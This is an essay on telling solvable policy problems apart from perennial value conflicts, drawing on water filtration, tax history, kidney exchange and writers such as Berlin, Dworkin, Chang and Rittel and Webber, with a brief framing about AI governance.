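# Solvable and perennial problems in public policy, and what the difference means for governing AI

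## What separates a solvable problem from a perennial one

A policy problem is solvable if it ends once somebody finds a design that works, and perennial if it returns in every generation because people want things they cannot all have at once. A government that treats a conflict of values as an engineering problem will keep funding studies that don't settle it, while the opposite mistake will lead it to tolerate harm it could have ended. People who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) need to make the same distinction, since some disputes about AI look like engineering problems and others look like old political disagreements about a new technology.

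### Clean water and the taxes of the rich

In the 1890s Albany, the capital of New York State, took most of its water from the Hudson River, which also carried sewage from Albany, Troy, Cohoes and other towns. Typhoid fever killed 85 people in Albany in an average year, according to the short notice *Water Filtration in America* (1901). The city began to supply filtered water on August 1, 1899, and typhoid killed 24 people there over the next eleven months.

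One good year in one city could be luck, but the economists Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees compared 25 large American cities between 1900 and 1940. They report in NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition* that filtering the water led to large falls in typhoid deaths. Filtration was also associated with a drop of 11 to 12% in infant deaths, far too little to explain how steeply those deaths fell over the period. Their results contradict a widely cited earlier finding that filtration contributed a large part of the overall fall in mortality. Filtration went a long way towards solving typhoid, and no party has since campaigned to reverse it, but it did not solve the whole problem of death in cities.

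The debate over how much the rich should pay towards the needs of the poor has had no such ending. The top rate of United States federal income tax was 7% in 1913, 77% in 1918, 24% in 1929, 94% in 1944, 70% in 1980, 28% in 1988 and 37% in 2018. The rate changed 39 times in the 105 years covered by FRED's *U.S Individual Income Tax* series, and no rate lasted longer than ten years.

The latest round came in November 2026, when Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth meant mostly to fund healthcare. The vote was 52.8% to 47.2%, as Hwang (2026) reported in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*. Neither side seems to think the matter is closed. The union behind the measure had already vowed to try again in 2028 if the legislature did not find the money some other way. At the same election, voters narrowly approved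 a ban on future taxes on financial assets and indefinitely extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Only another ballot measure can lift the ban.

### The two definitions, and their several names

A *solvable problem* has an end state that the main parties would all recognise as a solution and that better knowledge or design can bring about. A *perennial problem* keeps returning because it comes from a lasting conflict of values or a trade-off, so each settlement is provisional.

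Neither definition depends on difficulty. About 2.1 billion people still lack safely managed drinking water, according to UNICEF's *1 in 4 people globally still lack access to safe drinking water* (2025), more than a century after Albany opened its filters. The problem is nonetheless solvable, because everyone can say what its end would look like. A perennial problem also doesn't have to stay the same. A country with a top tax rate of 28% is quite different from one with a top rate of 94%, and a person may reasonably care a great deal which rate holds for the next ten years.

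The distinction between solvable and perennial problems has no single founding text. In 1973 the design theorist Horst Rittel and the planner Melvin Webber separated "tame" problems, which have a clear goal and a test of success, from "wicked" social problems, which have neither. Other policy writers distinguish technical problems from political ones. In *After half a century of 'wicked' policy problems* (2022), Brian Head writes that governments can settle technical issues quickly when people agree on the evidence and have little conflict over values. He expects only "temporary political accommodations" for the hard cases.

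These terms overlap but are not interchangeable. Head counts complexity and gaps in knowledge among the marks of a wicked problem, alongside enduring differences in values. A problem can therefore be wicked partly because nobody yet understands it, but that alone would not make it perennial. His list of wicked problems also includes water security, a label that covers both solvable and perennial questions. The question of how to keep typhoid out of the pipes has an answer that everybody would accept, but the question of who goes short in a drought does not.

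Outside politics, the psychologist John Gottman, who has studied couples in the laboratory since the 1970s, draws a similar distinction between solvable and perpetual disagreements. The Gottman Institute's *Marriage and Couples* puts the perpetual share at 69%, describes these problems as never resolved, and attributes them to personality differences. The institute's *Managing vs. Resolving Conflict in Relationships* calls the same 69% "unsolvable".

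In *John Gottman on Couples Therapy*, Gottman told Randall Wyatt that his team brought couples back after four years to talk again about the main issue in their marriage. In 69% of cases, they had the same issue and discussed it in exactly the same way, and in 31% they had solved it. The 69% figure therefore covers only each couple's main issue, not every problem in the marriage, and doesn't show that those issues were never solved. Gottman adds that perpetual problems do occasionally get resolved, and that one between him and his wife took five years, so it would have counted among the 69% at the four-year visit.

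The research shows that most serious disagreements between partners last a long time, but not that most are unsolvable. A couple may still be quarrelling because their characters clash or because they never learned to talk about money without shouting. Gottman's own practice allows for both. He teaches couples gentler ways to open a discussion so that they can resolve the solvable problems, and he tries to move them from "gridlock" to "dialogue" on the rest, so that they can disagree and stay fond of each other. A long-lasting policy problem may also be solvable, so governments need to know why it has lasted.

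### Three reasons why a problem persists

Some problems persist because people do not know enough to solve them. Such ignorance can last for centuries, but a single discovery can end it. Oxford, in England, suffered from typhoid for much of the nineteenth century, and in 1848 it drew its piped water from the lowest part of the city, close to the mouths of nearly all its sewers. *Water and Filth* (Vanderslott, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs the arguments that followed. University physicians mapped the deaths and called for drains, though they still half believed that foul air spread disease. Some of their opponents replied that floods improved the city's health by carrying the filth away, and others blamed cholera on a fungus or the soil. The physician William Budd was then gathering proof that typhoid travels mainly by water, but his work carried little authority in the town.

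Sometimes people know enough and share a goal, yet cannot organise themselves to reach it. Nobody in Oxford wanted typhoid, but the university would not pay for the reformers' plans, even though its representatives backed them, and many of the town's representatives opposed them. From 1849 into the 1860s the city commissioned one outside assessment after another and rejected every scheme because of the cost and disputes over who should pay. The deadlock broke around 1870, when typhoid reached the students, central government applied pressure, and cheap public loans became available, some of them repayable over more than a century. Vanderslott and colleagues credit the loans with achieving what decades of reports had not, because borrowing made the cost easier to bear. Typhoid killed 15 people in 1878 and 15 in 1884, but almost nobody between 1908 and 1915.

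The economist Mancur Olson described the general form of this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). People will not contribute to a good that everyone shares unless something gives them a reason to, because each would rather leave it to the others. *Deciding how to respond* (2025), a paper on how policymakers should approach AI systems, points out that Olson treated this failure as a design problem that incentives could fix. Oxford fits that framing fairly well. The quarrel over the bill was a conflict of interests, although the town also disliked losing autonomy to central government, which is a question of values. The problem was solvable because both sides wanted clean water, and better credit terms were enough to get them to build a system to supply it.

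Sometimes people have a *value conflict*, a disagreement about ends that would remain if everyone agreed on the facts. Opponents of California's billionaire tax warned that the very rich would leave the state and take their income tax payments with them. If an economist established beyond doubt how many would leave, and all fifty states agreed to levy the same tax so that nobody could escape it by moving to another, some voters would change sides, perhaps enough to change the result. But voters who think nobody should own a billion dollars while others go without a doctor would still disagree with those who think a fortune honestly made belongs to its maker.

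We cannot tell from the California result how many people disagreed in that way. Opponents outspent supporters by about ten to one, and Governor Gavin Newsom attacked the tax as a bad financial deal for the state, which is largely a claim about consequences. Many of the same voters must also have supported the higher tax on large incomes, so some of the disagreement was about the type of tax. The century of changing tax rates is better evidence of a lasting conflict, even if wars and slumps caused some of the changes.

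Only a conflict over the goal makes a problem perennial, but the three conditions can look alike to outsiders for decades. A visitor to Oxford in 1865 would have found two entrenched parties and a pile of rejected reports, and might well have concluded that the town and the university would never agree about drains.

### The trade-off frontier

A public question can be solvable at one time and become a value conflict later, even if what people want stays the same.

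A town's road scores 40 for speed and 40 for safety, where higher is better. Engineers find a new layout that scores 55 for both, ignoring building costs. At this stage the road is a solvable problem, because the new layout is better both for drivers in a hurry and for parents whose children cross the road on the way to school. If the town still has the old layout, either nobody has thought of the new one, or people do not believe the engineers' figures, or the council and the county are each waiting for the other to start work.

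Once the town builds the new layout, the engineers have no improvements left that please everybody. Raising the speed limit would make the road faster but more dangerous, and adding crossings would make it safer but slower.

| Option | Speed | Safety | Who ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old layout | 40 | 40 | Nobody |
| New layout | 55 | 55 | People who weigh the two about equally |
| New layout with a higher speed limit | 63 | 45 | People who care clearly more about speed |
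| New layout with more crossings | 45 | 63 | People who care clearly more about safety |

The three versions of the new layout lie on the *trade-off frontier*, the set of options where getting more of one valued thing means giving up some of another. The old layout lies inside the frontier, so it could be improved without giving anything up.

At the frontier, the best layout depends on how a resident weighs speed against safety. Suppose a resident gives speed a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and safety the remaining weight, 1 − *w*. The old layout is then worth 40 to that resident and the new one 55, whatever *w* is, so the engineers can recommend the new layout without asking anyone about their values. The version with the higher limit is worth 63*w* + 45(1 − *w*), or 45 + 18*w*, which beats 55 only if *w* is above about 0.56. The version with more crossings wins if *w* is below about 0.44.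 Between those two weights, the new layout is best without either change. The residents now all know the numbers in the table but still disagree, because the choice also depends on *w*, which engineers can't measure on the road.

Adding the two scores does not settle which layout is best, because plain addition sets *w* at one half, and the residents are arguing about whether speed and safety deserve equal weight. The new layout's total of 110, against 108 for each of its rivals, assumes that they do.

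A frontier leads to a quarrel only when people's weights differ, or when one person feels both pulls and cannot settle on a weight. If everyone in a town put *w* at 0.7, the council would raise the limit and the dispute would end. But even a town with one resident might keep changing the limit if that resident could not settle on a weight. Frontiers also move. Cars that brake by themselves might lift the road to 65 on both scales, and for a while everyone would gain again. After that the argument would resume from the new position, unless people were by then fast enough and safe enough to stop caring about the difference.

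Real towns have no such table, so they have to guess whether they are on the frontier or well inside it, and they can easily guess wrong. In 1898 somebody in Albany could have defended the typhoid deaths as an unavoidable consequence of using cheap river water, and this would have sounded realistic about trade-offs. A filter plant later showed how much room there was for improvement.

There are three competing views on how much of public policy is solvable and how much is perennial. The first is that better design solves most problems, and that what people call a clash of values is usually a poor design nobody has yet replaced. The second is that the core conflicts recur however good the design, because values such as liberty, equality and security conflict wherever people live together. The third is that most problems have both solvable and perennial parts, and that the useful work lies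 in separating them. The views differ on whether better design could usually advance all the competing goals further than the opposing parties believe, and on whether doing so calms a conflict or only moves it elsewhere. They also differ on whether anyone can separate disputes about facts from disputes about ends without implicitly taking a side.

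## The case that better design solves most policy problems

People who trust better design to solve most policy problems can accept that values conflict. They claim that most policy disputes happen well inside the trade-off frontier, so someone who looks hard enough will usually find an option that serves both sides better than any they are fighting over.

### Fixes that leave people as they are

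Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a centre of American nuclear research, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965 (Johnston, 2018, *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*). In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, Weinberg (1966) argued that social problems are hard because they arise from the separate decisions of very many people. To end one by persuasion or law, a government must get all those people to give up something they want now for a common gain later. A technical project needs far fewer decisions. Setting up the Manhattan Project was comparatively simple once President Roosevelt had chosen to pursue atomic energy. Weinberg therefore wanted devices that would remove social problems without changing anyone's attitudes, or at least make the problems easier to resolve.

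Weinberg borrowed the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's argument that a safer car would cut road deaths sooner and more surely than a campaign to teach careful driving. Another of his examples was the intrauterine device, which a woman has to decide to use only once, whereas she has to decide to take the pill every day. He also argued that mass production had made so many goods that capitalist countries achieved many of Marx's aims without his revolution. He even thought the inventors of the hydrogen bomb had done more for peace than religious leaders had, because the bomb left governments with no rational alternative to peace.

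Water was his fullest example. Governments had met each shortage by taking water from people who did not need it then or were too weak to object, as when southern California took water from the north and New York City took it from upstate. Critics wanted people to use less water or stop moving to dry places. Weinberg had some sympathy for them, but he asked what right an expert had to deny people green lawns and swimming pools if there was another way. Seawater could be used without taking anyone else's supply, so if desalination became cheap enough, nobody would have to decide who should go short.

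He expected huge nuclear desalting plants on dry coasts within ten to twenty years, and eventually desalted water cheap enough for farming. Governments built very few of these plants. Desalination later spread by other methods, and Israel and the Gulf states now get much of their drinking water from the sea. But the states along the Colorado River still fight over who should take less water.

Weinberg conceded that technological fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable" and to replace one social problem with another. The peace that depended on nuclear weapons was fragile, and the intrauterine device solved only part of the problem in places where a man's standing depended on how many children he had. He agreed with his critics that technology would never replace social engineering, and claimed only that it provides more options and more time. Even the safer car needed some social engineering,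 since a seat belt protects only people who fasten it, and many Americans didn't fasten theirs until their states passed laws requiring it.

Weinberg's confidence came from wartime and Cold War projects. But in *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, the lecture version of his argument, Weinberg (1966) said that the government first had to identify those problems as worth solving and "as being solvable". Success on such problems is little evidence that the same approach would work on poverty or race relations, and Weinberg was asking the government to give the new work to laboratories like his own. His list of examples also lacks a test for telling in advance which problems a device can fix. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson later proposed rules for doing this.

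### Politics as medicine

The same optimism extends from devices to laws and institutions. In *Conflict Vs. Mistake*, a 2018 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander called it "mistake theory", borrowing a commenter's distinction between mistake theorists and conflict theorists. Mistake theorists treat politics as science, engineering or medicine. They see the state as ill and citizens as doctors who disagree about the diagnosis but all want the patient to recover, so they value research and open debate most and think passion mainly gets in the way. Conflict theorists treat politics as war between blocs with opposed interests. In their view, an employee can debate a pay rise with the boss, but the result will depend mostly on how much power each has.

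Mistake theorists say that a revolution would leave the winners with the same policy problems and no new answers, and that anyone who had good answers could try them now. Conflict theorists reply that the powerful will bribe or ignore the experts, so the right policy will never be tried. Alexander leaned tentatively towards mistake theory. He called conflict theory "probably a less helpful way of viewing the world in general" but allowed that both could be partly true.

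Much of what Alexander describes as conflict is a clash of interests, in which a rich minority defends its money, and mistake theorists have an answer to some of these clashes. Oxford's town and university, for example, fought over the cost of drains until better loans made it manageable. A more serious difficulty for mistake theorists is what Alexander calls "hard" conflict theory, in which people clash because they hold different but sensible worldviews. For example, some want to end poverty by spreading modern industrial civilisation, while others want to preserve traditional cultures. Mistake theory also has a "hard" form, which holds that the questions are complicated and the evidence is still too weak to settle them, as with the contradictory studies of minimum wages, so people can argue for decades and still be disagreeing about facts.

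The physicist David Deutsch goes further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he writes that problems are inevitable and soluble. He argues that if people could never bring about some change, however much they knew, the explanation would have to be a law of nature. So people could achieve any change that the laws of nature permit, given the right knowledge, and evils such as disease and poverty persist because people do not yet know enough. Deutsch also objects to describing political decisions as a weighing of fixed options, because he thinks this leaves out the important part of a decision, which is inventing a new option.

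The argument works for each wish taken separately, but not for wishes that conflict. Physics allows a valley to become a reservoir or stay a meadow, but no amount of knowledge will make it both at once. Deutsch can answer that people may learn to want better things, since he believes that moral knowledge grows much as scientific knowledge does. He may be right, but then the problem ends because people have changed their aims, and Weinberg's purpose was to avoid waiting for that.

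### Pulling the rope sideways

In *Policy Tug-O-War*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson describes a method for finding new policy options. He pictures all possible policies as points in a space with thousands or millions of dimensions. Political arguments are about only a few of them, such as higher or lower taxes and more or less regulation. Hanson compares these to tug-of-war ropes with a team at each end. One more person pulling hardly moves the rope, and has little reason to be sure which way it should go. Someone who pulls it sideways meets less resistance and has a better chance of finding an improvement, because few people have looked in that direction.

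On taxes, this means leaving alone the overall rate and the share that the rich pay, and asking what else could change. Hanson wonders whether governments should tax leisure as well as work, tax height, or let this year's bill depend on last year's income. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *To Oppose Polarization, Tug Sideways*, he suggests that a commentator who has taken no side on the size of the military budget could argue for more navy and less army.

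Hanson cites the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, who found that a single dimension explains 85% of the variation in votes in the US Congress. This is good evidence that politicians disagree along very few dimensions, but it does not show that large gains are available on the others. Hanson bases that claim on his own examination of many policy topics.

He has also proposed an institution that would separate the two kinds of question, under the slogan "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Voters would still elect representatives, whose main task would be to define a measure of national welfare, including, for instance, how much weight to give clean air relative to income. Betting markets would then determine which policies best serve that measure.

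Suppose the measure of national welfare runs from 0 to 100 and somebody proposes a new port. Traders buy and sell two contracts, each of which pays one dollar per point of welfare in ten years. Trades in the first contract are cancelled and refunded if the government doesn't build the port, and trades in the second are cancelled and refunded if it does. If the first contract sells for $62 and the second for $58, traders on the whole expect welfare to be four points higher with the port, and the government builds it. People who know about ports can profit by correcting a wrong price, and people who trade only on strong feelings will tend to lose money.

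The scheme would confine conflicts over values to the legislature, but it would not end them. The town with the dangerous road would still have to decide how much weight to give speed against safety, and every lobby would try to write its own weighting into the measure. Prices could also mislead. If governments build ports only during economic booms, the first contract will trade at a high price because booms raise welfare, regardless of the port's own effect.

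### Kidney exchange

Kidney exchange is probably the best example of a reform that worked by avoiding a political dispute instead of taking a side. About 3,400 Americans died on the waiting list for a kidney in 2002. Some economists argued for a market in organs, most of the medical profession firmly opposed one, and the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 made buying or selling an organ a crime. In *Kidney Exchange*, Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2004) took the ban as fixed and looked for legal transplants that patients were missing.

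Many patients had a relative or friend who was willing to give them a kidney, but they could not accept it. A type O kidney can go to a patient of any blood type, a type A or B kidney to a patient of the same type or type AB, and a type AB kidney only to an AB patient. Even when the blood types are compatible, some patients have antibodies that rule out a particular donor. In these cases the donor typically did not donate, and the patient waited for a kidney from someone who had died.

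Suppose Maria has type A blood and her husband Tom, who wants to give her a kidney, has type B. David has type B blood, and his sister Ruth, who wants to give him a kidney, has type A. Neither donor is a match for the intended patient, but Ruth can give to Maria and Tom can give to David. Surgeons carry out all four operations at the same time because Tom might otherwise change his mind after Maria received her kidney. Ruth would already have donated hers, so David would have no kidney to offer in another exchange.

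Three patient-donor pairs can trade kidneys in a circle when no two of them can swap, as three couples did at Johns Hopkins in Baltimore in 2003. When no circle is possible, pairs can use a chain instead. If David has antibodies against Tom's kidney, Maria can still take Ruth's kidney. Tom's kidney then goes to a stranger on the waiting list, and David gets high priority for the next suitable kidney from a dead donor.

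With many pairs, someone has to decide which trades go ahead. In the procedure Roth and colleagues designed, each patient points to the best available kidney, or to a priority place on the waiting list if that is better, and each kidney points to the patient whose donor is offering it. Wherever the pointing forms a circle, those patients get the kidneys they pointed to and leave the pool. The rest point again, and once no circles remain, a fixed rule selects a chain. If it always picks the longest chain, a patient can sometimes get a better kidney by lying about which ones he prefers. Another rule removes any reason to lie and leaves no trade undone that would help one pair without hurting another.

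In simulations with 100 patient-donor pairs, about 55 patients got a living donor's kidney without an exchange, about 74 with two-pair swaps, and about 89 with the full design. The last figure assumes that compatible pairs also join the pool in the hope of a better match, so it was likely to be optimistic.

Chains can also start with a donor who offers a kidney without naming a recipient. That kidney goes to Maria, Tom gives his to the patient in the next pair, and so on until the last donor gives to someone on the waiting list. Each pair receives a kidney before giving one, so surgeons don't have to operate on everyone at once. If Tom backs out, the chain stops, but the next patient still has a donor to trade with.

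New England hospitals performed four two-pair exchanges from 2001 through 2003, along with 17 trades for priority on the waiting list. In 2024 American surgeons transplanted 6,419 kidneys from living donors, about 1,500 of them (23.4%) through exchanges, according to Lentine, Smith and colleagues in the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*. Exchanges accounted for about 5% of all kidney transplants in the country. The National Kidney Registry, an exchange organisation, counts 1,744 transplants of its own that year, more than the national total for exchanges, so it evidently uses a broader definition.

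No money passes between the pairs, though one could argue on a strict reading of the law that each donor gets something valuable in return. The transplant profession declared two-pair exchange ethically acceptable in 2000, and the body that runs the waiting list published a legal opinion that exchanges did not break the 1984 law. Congress removed the remaining doubt in 2007 by specifying, in the Charlie W. Norwood Living Organ Donation Act, that paired donation does not involve the "valuable consideration" the ban forbids. Supporters and opponents of organ sales could both back exchange without conceding anything to the other side.

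### The dispute over paying donors

Kidney exchange has not ended the shortage. In 2024, 3,743 American adults died on the waiting list, and transplant centres removed another 4,901 who had become too sick for the operation. Exchange makes better use of the kidneys people already offer, and perhaps brings in a few more. One way to attract many more would be to reward donors, but that would reopen the moral dispute that exchange avoided.

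A bill now in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *End Kidney Deaths Act* (2025), would give a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years to anyone who donates a kidney without knowing who will receive it. The credit is refundable, so a donor who owes no tax would get it in cash. Donors would not qualify if they knew anyone due to receive an organ because of their gift, including patients further down a chain of kidney exchanges. Supporters value these donors partly because they can start such chains. According to Hunner's *Let's end kidney deaths* (2025), one such gift nearly always does so and usually saves three or more lives, though this is a supporter's blog post and may overstate the benefit.

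The bill would add a sentence to the 1984 law saying that the credit is not "valuable consideration". The 2007 act settled a technical doubt about swaps in the same way, but this bill would write one side's position in the dispute into law. Anyone who objects to paying for kidneys will regard $50,000 as payment whatever the statute calls it.

Opponents of paying organ donors expect the money to attract mostly poor people, and they worry that unpaid donors will stop coming forward. A trial could test both of these factual concerns. But the Declaration of Istanbul, issued by transplant professionals in 2008, treats commerce in organs as an injustice that governments should prohibit, and some people believe that body parts should have no price at all. A successful trial would not resolve these moral objections. Supporters also argue on moral grounds that it is wrong to let people die when a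 willing adult would accept a fair reward for saving them.

The American Nephrology Nurses Association's *119th Congress Legislative Tracking Chart* (2026) listed 17 Republican and 30 Democratic cosponsors for the bill as of September 1, 2026, and no action since it went to two committees in April 2025. Many bills stall for reasons unrelated to their merits, so the delay is weak evidence of a moral deadlock. The mix of cosponsors suggests that disagreement over the bill does not follow party lines.

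A milder bill, the Living Donor Protection Act, has moved faster. *Senate HELP Committee Passage of the Living Donor Protection Act* (National Kidney Foundation, 2026) explains that it would stop life, disability and long-term care insurers from discriminating against donors and would clarify donors' right to medical leave. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in early December 2026, according to the PKD Foundation (2026), a charity for people with polycystic kidney disease. The bill would remove penalties for giving a kidney without paying donors, so senators could support it whatever they thought about rewards.

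### Who loses from a sideways pull

Critics of the design view say that a sideways pull, a change outside the main political dispute, becomes contested itself once people notice who loses by it. Hanson's tax on height would leave the overall tax rate and the share paid by the rich unchanged, but it would give tall people a new grievance. Shifting money from the army to the navy would bring work to towns with shipyards and cuts to towns with army bases. Hanson anticipates some of this on Overcoming Bias, warning that party loyalists will suspect a sideways puller of secretly helping the enemy. He answers that nearly everyone likes cost-effectiveness and that political coalitions rarely want to oppose it openly. But people have to decide which aims count, and whose, before they can call a policy cost-effective.

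Kidney exchange involves this kind of choice. Roth and colleagues call a result efficient if no pair could do better without another pair doing worse, and that definition leaves out patients who have no willing donor. When a type O patient trades a donor's type A kidney for priority on the waiting list, the others on the list gain a type A kidney and lose a type O one. Type O patients without a donor then wait longer, because they can take only type O kidneys.

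The designers answered with a simulation in which moving 100 pairs from simple swaps to the full design cut the number of type O patients who had to join the ordinary waiting list from about 22 to about 6. Only about four were sent to the front of the list. Type O patients who join the list once the system is running should therefore gain. Roth and colleagues acknowledge that someone who has already waited three years could still lose, because that person gains less from having fewer newcomers on the list and loses more when somebody is placed ahead. They also offer a version of the rules that sends more type O kidneys to the waiting list but leaves the pairs somewhat worse off, so hospitals choosing between the versions have to decide which patients should get priority.

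Access to living donors is also unequal. Lentine and colleagues report that Black patients were 30.5% of adults on the waiting list at the end of 2024 but only 13.0% of adults who received a kidney from a living donor that year. For White patients, the figures were 35.1% and 59.9%. Exchange did not create this gap, since most living-donor transplants happen outside it. But a scheme that makes living donors more useful will first help the patients who can find one.

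A defender of design can accept all of this and still prefer the exchange. Creating new losers does not make the old arrangement better, and designers who can measure the losses can change the rules to share the gains. This reply works only if there are gains to share. With 1,500 transplants a year, the exchange can do something for type O patients, and a dispute over how much to do is milder than one over selling organs. A tax on height would mostly shift taxes from short people to tall people, leaving very little with which to compensate the tall.

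## Why some conflicts recur however well policy is designed

Some disputes might survive any design, because the people involved disagree about what the design should achieve. In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, first given as a lecture in 1958, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1969) argued that if everyone agreed on ends, only questions of means would remain. These would be technical and "capable of being settled by experts or machines", like the questions engineers and doctors settle. Berlin thought that ends themselves conflict, so political problems cannot all become technical ones. He pointed out that people who put their faith in a final triumph of reason, or in a workers' revolution, had to believe they could.

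The long quarrel over Oxford's drains suggests that people who agree on ends may still have more to argue about than Berlin supposed. Berlin could reply that the town and the university did not fully agree on ends, since each also wanted to keep its money. But if that counts as a disagreement about ends, very few public problems are purely technical.

### Goods that exclude one another

Berlin's view is a form of *value pluralism*, which holds that there are several basic values, that they can conflict, and that no single scale ranks them in every case. Some goods exclude one another by their nature. If strong people are free to do whatever they like, weak people will have little freedom. Berlin quotes the old saying "Freedom for the pike is death for the minnows". A law that makes children go to school restricts liberty for the sake of knowledge. Berlin supported such laws, and said he would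 feel guilty if he were never willing to give up some of his own freedom to reduce glaring inequality.

Berlin insisted that a society that gives up liberty for equality may have made the right choice but now has less liberty. Some people who favoured restrictions said that they increased freedom in a "social" or "economic" sense, so nobody had given anything up. Berlin thought this was a confusion. If he is right, the losing side in a political dispute can have a real complaint even when the decision was correct, which helps to explain why people reopen these disputes.

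Berlin argued that nothing guarantees that all good things fit together, and that ordinary experience suggests they don't. He called the belief in a formula to harmonise all human ends "demonstrably false", which is a stronger conclusion than his argument supports, because people's failure to find such a formula so far does not prove that none exists. He also held this belief responsible for mass killing, because people who expect perfect harmony can justify almost any sacrifice to reach it. That is a reason to fear the belief, but it does not show that it is false.

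### Whether better definitions would remove the conflict

In *Do Values Conflict?*, a lecture published in 2001, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that liberty and equality seem to conflict only because people define them badly. If liberty means doing whatever one likes without interference, a law against theft reduces it. Defining equality as equal wealth whatever people choose to do would require a government to ban trade, since the better traders would soon be richer than everyone else.

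Dworkin thought that a good definition of a value such as liberty or equality should show what people lose when a government compromises it. In his view, people lose nothing worth having when the law stops them from taking a stranger's wallet, and nothing bad happens when the state refuses to top up the income of someone who could have worked but preferred not to. He therefore defined liberty as the freedom to use the resources that a fair system has given you, as long as you respect other people's rights. His version of equality allows differences in wealth that come from people's choices, but not those that come from bad luck, such as being born without marketable talents.

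To correct for luck, the government would estimate how much insurance against poverty people would have bought if everyone could have bought it on equal terms. It would collect the premiums as taxes and pay out to people who earned less than the insured amount. The tax would not reduce liberty in Dworkin's sense, because the taxpayer was never fairly entitled to the money.

Critics have looked for conflicts that survive the new definitions. Suppose everyone in a country has a right to basic healthcare, and only a few people have the talent to treat the victims of an epidemic. Those few suffer from winter depression and will not work in winter for any amount of money. The government must either force them to work or leave the winter patients untreated, so it violates somebody's rights either way. The example is contrived, but governments that conscript soldiers face a similar choice.

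The philosopher Carl Knight argues that Dworkin's opponents need to show much less than this. It is enough that two values give reasons for incompatible actions. For example, a government might have to choose between giving two people five units of benefit each, which is more equal, and giving one of them four and the other nine, which adds up to more. Dworkin could probably accept that reasons compete in this way, since he denied only that governments have to do wrong whatever they choose.

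The weaker kind of conflict is enough to make a policy problem perennial, because citizens can argue about equality and growth for generations even if neither choice wrongs anyone. Adopting Dworkin's definitions would not end the argument, since he regarded disputes over what liberty and equality mean as part of politics. Californians who disagree about taxing billionaires could adopt his terms and still disagree about which fortunes a fair system would have allowed.

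### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang raises a different objection, that people can compare options even when the values behind them differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incomparable if no positive relation, such as "better than", holds between them. Philosophers have usually assumed that there are three such relations: better, worse and equally good. Chang's *The possibility of parity* (2002) argues for a fourth, being "on a par".

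A graduate choosing between a career in accounting and one in skydiving may think neither is better. If the accounting job then paid an extra $100 a year, the graduate might well be just as torn as before. In that case the careers were not equal, because if they had been, the extra money would have made accounting the better choice.

The careers may still be comparable. A miserable career in skydiving is plainly worse than a good one in accounting. If the skydiving career improved in tiny steps until it was as attractive as the one the graduate was considering, it would be odd for one of those steps to make the comparison impossible, so Chang concludes that the two careers are comparable at every step. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this looks like the ancient puzzle in which taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap. Repeating a harmless step many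 times can lead to a false conclusion, so Chang's chain of small steps may not prove much.

The argument about the extra $100 does not depend on that chain, and it matters more for policy. If two options are on a par, slightly improving one will not settle the choice. A council that wants to build houses on a meadow will not win over the meadow's defenders by adding ten trees to the plan.

Chang's *Hard Choices* argues that such choices are hard because the options are on a par, not because we are ignorant or unable to compare them. A government that faces one can therefore compare its options and choose sensibly, and its successor can look at the same facts and just as sensibly choose the other option. Pluralism thus gives reasonable people grounds to keep changing policy, without making policy irrational.

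### Wicked problems

Rittel and Webber's *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) reached a similar conclusion from the experience of city planners. They wrote the first version in 1969, when Americans were protesting against new highways, urban renewal and school programmes. They found it odd that the public had turned against professionals just as the professionals were getting good at their jobs. They argued that earlier generations had already done the easier work, such as paving streets, piping in clean water and building sewers, which nearly everyone had wanted. An increasingly varied public held different values on the problems that remained, and the methods used for the earlier work did not solve them.

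Rittel and Webber called a problem "tame" when the person solving it knows what the task is and can tell when it is done. Their examples included forcing checkmate in five moves and working out the structure of an unknown chemical compound. They counted nearly all public policy issues as "wicked", including where to put a freeway and how high to set a tax, and listed ten properties that distinguish wicked problems from tame ones.

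Nobody can fully state a wicked problem before choosing how to deal with it. Poverty, for example, might come from a weak economy, a lack of skills or poor health. Someone who blames a lack of skills has already decided to look for the remedy in education. An analyst with a clear objective and a list of constraints can calculate the best plan, but Rittel and Webber thought that setting the objective and the constraints was the wicked part. Under Hanson's proposal for betting markets, legislators would still do that part.

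Wicked problems also have no stopping rule like checkmate in chess. More work might always produce a better plan, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. People then judge the plan by their own values and interests, and nobody has the authority to say whose judgement is correct. They can call the plan better or worse, or good enough, but they can't call it true or false the way they could a chemical formula.

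Planners also cannot learn by trial and error as freely as chess players, who do little harm by losing a game. By the time a city has built a freeway to see how it works, it has spent the money and changed many people's lives. Trying to undo the damage creates another set of wicked problems. Rittel and Webber concluded that social problems are never solved and are at best "re-solved", again and again.

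Some of these properties also fit solvable problems such as Oxford's drains, which would have been expensive to dig up again. The property that makes a problem perennial is that people judge the result by conflicting values. Rittel and Webber say this most directly at the end of their paper, where they write that one group's solution is another group's problem. Their claim that social problems are never solved is hard to reconcile with their own list of successes, and later critics have attacked the "wicked" label.

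Rittel and Webber suggested that it is "morally objectionable" for a planner to treat a wicked problem as a tame one, to tame it too early, or to deny that social problems are wicked. They make this charge in one sentence, but other parts of the paper help support it. Scientists do not blame a colleague whose hypothesis turns out to be false, but people have to live with the harm a planner's mistakes cause. An expert who presents a contested plan as the correct answer also promotes a personal view of what is good while appearing neutral.

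Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, argued in *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) that applied research can tell people how to reach a given end, but that when their ends conflict, they must work out what they are trying to do before they have a problem that research can solve. For example, engineers can use established techniques to build a road once they know which road to build. Deciding which one to build is a muddled question of geography, money and politics, and the engineers face a similar muddle again if the new road destroys a neighbourhood.

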